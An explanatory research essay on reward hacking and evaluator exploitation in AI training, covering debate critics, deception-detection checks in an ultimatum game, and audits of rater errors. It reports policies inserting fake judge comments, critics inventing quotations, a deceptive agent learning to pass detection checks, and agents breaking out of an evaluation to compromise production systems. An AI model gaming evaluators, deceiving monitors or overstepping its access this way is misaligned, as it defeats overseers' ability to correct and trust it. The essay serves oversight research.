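Another option is to make the answers easier to evaluate. In a prover-verifier game, developers train one model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, can evaluate. If the small model can follow a solution, a busy rater probably can too. Elasky and colleagues point out that this trains for clear reasoning, which doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. A clearly written wrong answer is easier to catch, but only if someone checks it instead of treating clarity as another sign of correctness.

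The size of an answer matters as well. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of her code because she can't inspect it, even if it is better than the small patch she would accept. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this as

P(accept) = σ(κ(ΔV − ρg(d)))

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for her, d is the size of the change, and g turns that size into a burden. The constant ρ measures how much the burden puts her off, and κ how sharply she responds. In the paper's illustration, the improvement equals d and the burden is d², with ρ at 0.5 and κ at 1. She then accepts a change of size 1 with probability 62 percent and a change of size 3, which would help her three times as much, with probability 18 percent.

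In simulations without human participants, an AI assistant that took the evaluator's limits into account made better proposals when evaluation was the bottleneck. The idea suggests a use for rater models that doesn't require knowing the evaluator's reasoning level. The developer could model what she can check and have the policy write answers within that range.

Automatic tests remove the rater. A program can run the policy's code or compare its final answer with a known one, and confident prose doesn't change the result. This helped in the run where Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. But many tasks have no such test, and a weak test, like the two easy ones in their programming task, is only another cue that the policy can learn to satisfy without being correct.

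A policy can also attack the test itself. Formenti and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, trying to score highly on an internal evaluation, exploited weaknesses in its infrastructure to reach the internet. They then compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Automatic tests protect against persuasive wrong answers, but they also need to be secured against attack.

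### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

A developer could also use a policy's ability to exploit evaluators to find their weak points before training begins. Formenti and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing that move. The leader plans for the follower's best response, so unlike a level-k player, it doesn't have to guess how many steps the follower will reason.

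The evaluator in their game consists of five preference models, each trained on different data to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The leader writes an answer to a prompt, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative. The follower earns reward when the five models disagree about which answer is better, and the leader earns reward when they agree. The developer can then ask people to judge the comparisons on which the models disagree most.

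Disagreement among the five models was a fairly good sign of error. Their average prediction matched the test standard on 92.0 percent of the comparisons with the least disagreement and 59.4 percent of those with the most. After training, 9.6 percent of the comparisons the two players produced both caused high disagreement and exposed a mistake, up from 4.4 percent before.

The apparent doubling came from flagging far more comparisons. Training raised the share with high disagreement from 10.0 to 33.7 percent. About 30 percent of those exposed a mistake after training, compared with about 44 percent before, judging from the published figures. On these numbers, a developer would find more mistakes per human judgement by generating more answers with the untrained models and asking people about the most disputed ones. This matters because human judgements usually cost much more than generated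 text.

The test standard was another language model, so a human rater wouldn't necessarily consider the mistakes to be mistakes. Formenti and colleagues also haven't tested whether correcting them makes the evaluator harder to exploit. If all five models learned from raters who trust quotations, they would probably all rate quotations highly, and the search would miss the error that a level-2 policy exploits.

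### Helpers that learn to please the judge

One objection to AI critics is that they have the same incentive as the policy. A critic rewarded for convincing a judge will learn whatever convinces that judge, so it becomes a level-2 player too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this objection so far, although its judge was an AI model.

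Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In another, the same model also learned to write critiques. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critique earned 1 − r.

Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

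| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small. The lasting accuracy matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they kept some critiques from explaining a subtle error properly. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it was rewarded for getting them rejected. When the judge was weakened, the critic invented quotations from the solution and accused the policy of misreading the problem. Letting the policy reply to the critique made up for much of the judge's weakness,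 although both models used capital letters and bold text in their arguments.

So the objection is correct about what critics learn, but it doesn't follow that they are useless. The policy's tricks get wrong answers approved, while the critic's tricks get right answers rejected, and these errors affect training differently. Return to the check that catches 70 percent of wrong answers, and suppose that it now also causes the rater to reject a share f of right ones. Her accuracy is

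88 − 60f percent

She is right 82 percent of the time with f at 10 percent, and about 60 percent of the time with f at 47 percent, which is no better than if she approved everything. But even then she approves 53 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, so a policy trained on her verdicts still gains by being right, which it wouldn't if she approved everything. This may be why the policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment kept improving with critics that bluffed.

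A helper can also learn from signals other than approval. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so quite well, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Both methods need verified answers, but a developer could train a critic on problems with known answers and use it on others. The evidence-only help that Jain and colleagues tested avoids the problem in another way, by giving the rater evidence to read and leaving the verdict to her.

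No helper in these experiments learned from the approval of human judges. Carro and colleagues used already trained models as debaters, and Kenton and colleagues trained critics against an AI judge with a known bias toward length. People have other biases, and a word limit won't stop a critic from exploiting them. A useful next experiment would train one critic on human verdicts and another on known errors, then compare how many right answers each persuades new raters to reject.

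## Whether an evaluator can detect a policy that reasons beyond it

A rater who trusts quotations has little reason to ask for better checks, because the answers look right to her. In level-k models, she couldn't work out what was happening even if she tried, because a player can represent only players below its own level, and a level-2 policy is above hers. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lower-level player can still protect itself, because it may notice that the other side's behaviour, or its own payoff, doesn't fit any player it can represent.

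### Players missing from the list

A level-2 policy has a picture of a level-1 rater, which includes her picture of a level-0 writer. To form a complete picture of the policy, the rater would have to include its picture of her, which would have to include the picture she was forming. Alon and colleagues attribute the limit to this paradox of self-reference, and say all models of nested beliefs share it.

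The rater therefore has to explain whatever she sees using the writers she can represent. Suppose she can represent two, both sincere. One knows 90 percent of the answers and the other knows 60 percent, and both attach quotations to 80 percent of their right answers and 30 percent of their wrong ones. Overall, the better-informed writer attaches quotations to 75 percent of answers and the other to 60 percent.

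Now a level-2 policy that knows 60 percent of the answers sends the evaluator 20 answers, all with quotations. If she started with even odds, she is now 99 percent sure, by Bayes' rule, that she is dealing with the better-informed writer on her list. Yet even that writer would include quotations in 20 answers in a row only 0.3 percent of the time. Bayes' rule only compares the writers on her list, so she can't use it to discover that the actual writer is missing.

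People aren't as strictly limited as players in the model. If someone explains to a rater how training works, she may start to reason at level 3. She would still have no conception of a level-4 policy. In the quotation example, however, that policy writes like the sincere writer and does no harm.

### A sender that passes for random

Alon and colleagues tested their idea in simulations, without people or language models. Their main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. The paper numbers depth from −1, so its −1, 0 and 1 are levels 0, 1 and 2 here.

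| Player | Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random sender | 0 | Makes each of the 11 possible offers equally often |
| Threshold sender | 0 | Starts near zero and offers more after a refusal, but values only what it keeps above a threshold (0.1 or 0.5) |
| Receiver | 1 | Infers which level-0 sender it faces and responds to that sender |
| Deceptive sender | 2 | Predicts what the receiver will infer and exploits it |

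The receiver refuses low offers from a threshold sender because refusing raises the next offer. A random sender's next offer doesn't depend on the reply, so the receiver gains nothing by refusing and accepts any offer.

The deceptive sender therefore tries to look random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still takes it for a random sender, because low offers never count against that explanation. A random sender is as likely to produce one particular run of low offers as any other sequence, with probability (1/11)^12 over the whole game. On average, the deceptive sender kept 40 percent more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70 percent more if its threshold was 0.5.

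### Two checks and a threat

Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver two checks, one on the sender's behaviour and one on its own payoff.

For the behaviour check, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each sender on its list. It compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. If the real offers shrink much more or much less than a sender's simulated offers, that sender fails the check.

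For the payoff check, the receiver compares its total earnings with the totals in similar simulations. A sender on the list passes if

q(ω) ≤ total earnings so far ≤ q(1−ω)

where q(ω) is the total that a share ω of the simulations fall below. With ω at 0.1, the check accepts the middle 80 percent of totals. Suppose a sender offers 0.5 in the first round and 0.1 in each later one. By the third round it has paid out 0.7, while about nine in ten random senders would have paid at least 0.8, so the receiver can rule out a random sender.

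A sender that fails either check stays off the list for the rest of the game. When the list is empty, the receiver refuses every further offer, and neither side earns anything more. In a zero-sum game, the receiver instead switches to the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. Refusing everything hurts the receiver too, but it serves as a threat to the sender. A level-2 sender can simulate the receiver, including its checks, so it can foresee the punishment and try to avoid it.

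In the simulations, the deceptive senders still posed as random ones, but they varied their offers more and paid enough to stay within the limits for longer. Exploitation became less profitable, with the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's falling by more than 40 percent. The checks still don't reveal what the sender is. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that it has learned a new deception that satisfies the checks.

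A smaller gap in earnings doesn't always leave the receiver better off. Without the checks, the receiver earned about 0.1 per round from a deceptive sender. The best settings for the checks doubled that against the sender with the low threshold. The sender with the high threshold soon triggered the punishment, and the receiver earned less than 0.1 except at the mildest settings. The outcome with this sender was fairer mainly because the sender lost a lot too.

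Heller and Mohlin derive a more general condition for deterrence. They divide the cost of an extra level of sophistication by the probability that a player at that level deceives the least sophisticated opponent, and call the smallest such ratio the effective cost of deception. In most games where players can punish each other, the best joint outcome is stable only if a player would gain less than the effective cost by deviating from it. If an extra level costs 0.1 and deception works half the time, the effective cost is 0.2. A detector that halves the success rate raises the effective cost to 0.4, so even an imperfect detector might deter deception.

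### False alarms

The checks often punish a sender that really is random. The probability of a false alarm was below one half at the mildest settings and close to 1 at the strictest. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive.

The design of the payoff check makes many of these errors unavoidable. With ω at 0.1, about 20 percent of truly random senders fall outside the limits in any given round, and with ω at 0.3 about 60 percent do. A single failure removes a sender permanently. The check also fires when the receiver earns more than expected, though a designer could easily change that.

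At the mildest settings, false alarms cut the receiver's average earnings with a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4 per round. The best gain against a deceptive sender was also about 0.1. On these figures, the checks are worth having only if the receiver meets deceptive senders at least as often as random ones.

False alarms would do less harm if they led to a question instead of ending the game. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for deceptive proposals in negotiations. It calculates what a proposal would be worth to each player and combines this with features of the text. Its alarms were right much more often than those of a language model, which flagged many true messages as deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that future tools could let people question suspicious proposals. However, the method needs a way to calculate what a proposal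 is worth, and nobody has an equivalent for most answers that raters judge.

### What a rater can check

The behaviour check is the easiest part to transfer to ratings. A rater sees many answers and may not notice a pattern across them, but the developer can count how often the pattern occurs. In the quotation example, a sincere writer who knows 60 percent of the answers quotes in 60 percent of them, and one who knows everything quotes in 80 percent. A policy that always quotes therefore doesn't match any sincere writer with these habits.

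Less extreme changes are ambiguous. If the share of answers with quotations rises to 70 percent, the policy may have learned to answer 80 percent of the questions, or it may just be adding quotations to wrong answers. Counting cues also fails if training makes an existing cue more convincing without making it more common, as with the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' reading task.

The payoff check is harder to transfer because a rater's payoff depends on whether her verdicts are right, and she rarely finds out whether they are. This is a serious loss because in the ultimatum game the payoff check was usually triggered before the behaviour check.

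Punishment also works differently in training, where a rater who rejects one answer doesn't end the game. A threat has no effect on a policy that only has habits, because training changes the policy only through penalties that occur. The developer can stop the run, return to an earlier version or collect new ratings. Alon and colleagues suggest comparing a language model's output with what would be expected in context, and blocking users who use the model for manipulation. They haven't tested this, and it targets people who misuse a model rather than a policy that learned to mislead its raters.

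Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't make up for the missing payoff check just by studying the approvals more closely. Their paper is about automatic checkers, but the argument applies to any evaluator that doesn't change during training.

An evaluator could approve exactly the same answers in two possible worlds, one where all the approved answers are right and one where some are wrong. The reward depends only on approval, so training runs the same way in both. The records of prompts, answers, approvals and network updates therefore have the same distribution, and any alarm based on them will go off equally often in both worlds, no matter how much data the same evaluator provides.

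Adjusting training based on these records also cannot guarantee fewer approved errors without losing right answers. If an approved right answer were instead wrong, and an approved wrong answer were instead right, the records would be the same but the developer would need the opposite adjustment.

The behaviour check can still be useful despite this, but counting quotations reveals a problem only if the developer assumes something about how sincere writers use them. The check would also flag a policy that had learned every answer and had started to quote every time.

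### An audit by untimed experts

The nearest equivalent to the payoff check is to find out how often the raters are wrong. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of answers that the policy has already written, and ask ordinary raters to judge them under their usual conditions.
2. Give the same answers to experts who have sources and no time limit, without showing them the raters' verdicts.
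3. Continue until the experts have found 100 wrong answers, and count how many of those the raters approved.
4. Compare the result with the share of wrong answers that the raters approve when the starting policy writes them.

Suppose raters normally approve 30 percent of wrong answers, but they approve 48 of the 100 in the audit. Measured in standard errors, the gap is

(0.48 − 0.30) / √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 3.9

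Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large. These rates are realistic, since they nearly match what Wen and colleagues found in their programming task. But the calculation treats the 30 percent as known exactly. If it also comes from 100 wrong answers, the gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it's worth measuring the baseline on a larger sample.

Even with a well-measured baseline, an audit of this size would have only about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of 13 percentage points, and it could easily miss smaller changes. The audit also takes more work as policies improve, because finding 100 wrong answers requires checking about 250 answers if 40 percent are wrong, but 2,000 if only 5 percent are.

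Checking only approved answers takes less work and is still informative. If raters approve a share p of answers, and a share q of those approved answers are wrong, then p(1 − q) of all answers are both approved and right. Suppose approval rises from 60 to 70 percent while q rises from 20 to 35 percent. The share of answers that are both approved and right then falls from 48 to 45.5 percent, even though the higher approval rate looks like progress.

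A clear gap in the audit is good evidence that the trained policy's answers exploit an error the raters make. It doesn't show how many steps the policy reasons or whether it intends to mislead anyone. In the Forth Bridge example, the policy with the date habit would produce the same gap as the one that reasons about its reader. Looking inside the network might one day distinguish the two, though the probe Wen and colleagues tried helped little. A more useful next step for the developer is probably to plant cues and find out which ones mislead the raters.

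### Other causes of the same gap

Raters might approve a larger share of the policy's wrong answers after training only because more of its remaining mistakes are on hard questions. Suppose raters approve 10 percent of wrong answers to easy questions and 50 percent of wrong answers to hard ones, and the starting policy's mistakes are split evenly between the two. Raters then approve 30 percent of its wrong answers. If training teaches the policy most of the easy questions, so that 95 percent of its remaining mistakes are on hard ones, the rate rises to 48 percent without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. An audit can avoid this problem by comparing only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did.

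The raters might also have changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters' preferences may shift during long periods of stressful or distressing work, and that averaging over many raters might not remove the effect. They describe how to test this hypothesis but report no results. Auditors can easily guard against the effect by mixing old and new answers in the same session and hiding which policy wrote them.

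### When the experts are wrong

An audit can also miss a real gap. Suppose raters approve 48 of 100 wrong answers, and the experts also mistake 20 of those 48 for right answers. The experts then find only 80 wrong answers, of which the raters approved 28. The measured rate is 35 percent, only about one standard error above 30 percent. More convincing wrong answers are more likely to drop out of the audit, so finding a clear gap is more informative than finding none.

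Experts miss errors, or at least disagree about them. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compares physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medication. An expert found factual errors in 39 of 70 ChatGPT answers, a beginner in 32 and an advanced evaluator in only 23. All three almost always preferred the physicians' answers, but their agreement about which answers contained errors was too weak to be reliable, so a single specialist's verdict is a shaky standard of truth.

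Adding a second auditor helps only if the two don't make the same mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters labelled language models' replies as correct, incorrect or abstained. Nineteen of the replies that both raters labelled only asked for missing information. The rules called for "abstained", but both raters marked all 19 as incorrect. A later review, which used AI assistance, changed 247 labels. Auditors should therefore check a sample of their labels against the written rules, as well as against each other.

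AI auditors would be much cheaper, but they disagree too. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences between pairs of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that people had picked the wrong answer in 18.4 percent of randomly chosen pairs. It confirmed 191 errors in total, but at least two of three AI models agreed on only 118 of them, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were. At present, AI auditors seem better suited to choosing which answers an expert should check than to replacing the expert.

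### Comparisons of approval with correctness

In the debate experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues compared an AI judge's verdicts with an answer key throughout training. They defined reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones:

MCC = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D))

Here A is the number of right answers the judge approves, B the wrong ones it approves, C the right ones it rejects and D the wrong ones it rejects. In the quotation example, the level-1 rater starts with A at 48, B and C at 12 and D at 28, which gives 0.5. Once the policy always quotes and she approves everything, the formula becomes 0/0, which people usually count as zero. Unlike the false positive rate, this measure also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers, so it is a good choice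 for audits of methods such as debate.

Some audits find no sign of a problem. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a blind comparison of a trained policy with its base model on 100 science questions. The human annotator preferred the trained policy on 72 questions and the base model on 6, with the rest tied or unclear. On the questions where the annotator and the automatic score each favoured one of the models, they agreed in 69 of 72 cases. The audit supports the claim that training really improved the policy, but it compared overall quality and didn't count errors that the evaluator had approved. The annotator also saw a reference answer, which most raters don't have.

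Audits can also change what the policy learns. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

Moya and colleagues then audited accepted answers and adjusted each training update to make the wrong answers they found less likely. They removed any part of the adjustment that would, to a first approximation, have changed the overall approval rate, so that right answers would replace wrong ones. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a quarter of them.

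Partial auditing did very well here, but the task made it easy. Most of the errors probably came from copying the hint, so a few audited examples could represent the rest. The main theorem requires audits to cover every kind of approved error the policy still makes, and the checker in the analysis never rejects a right answer. Human raters do reject right answers, and a policy that answers many kinds of questions can be wrong in many ways. The audit labels in this experiment were also always correct, while experts auditing a real policy would sometimes reward errors that fooled them.
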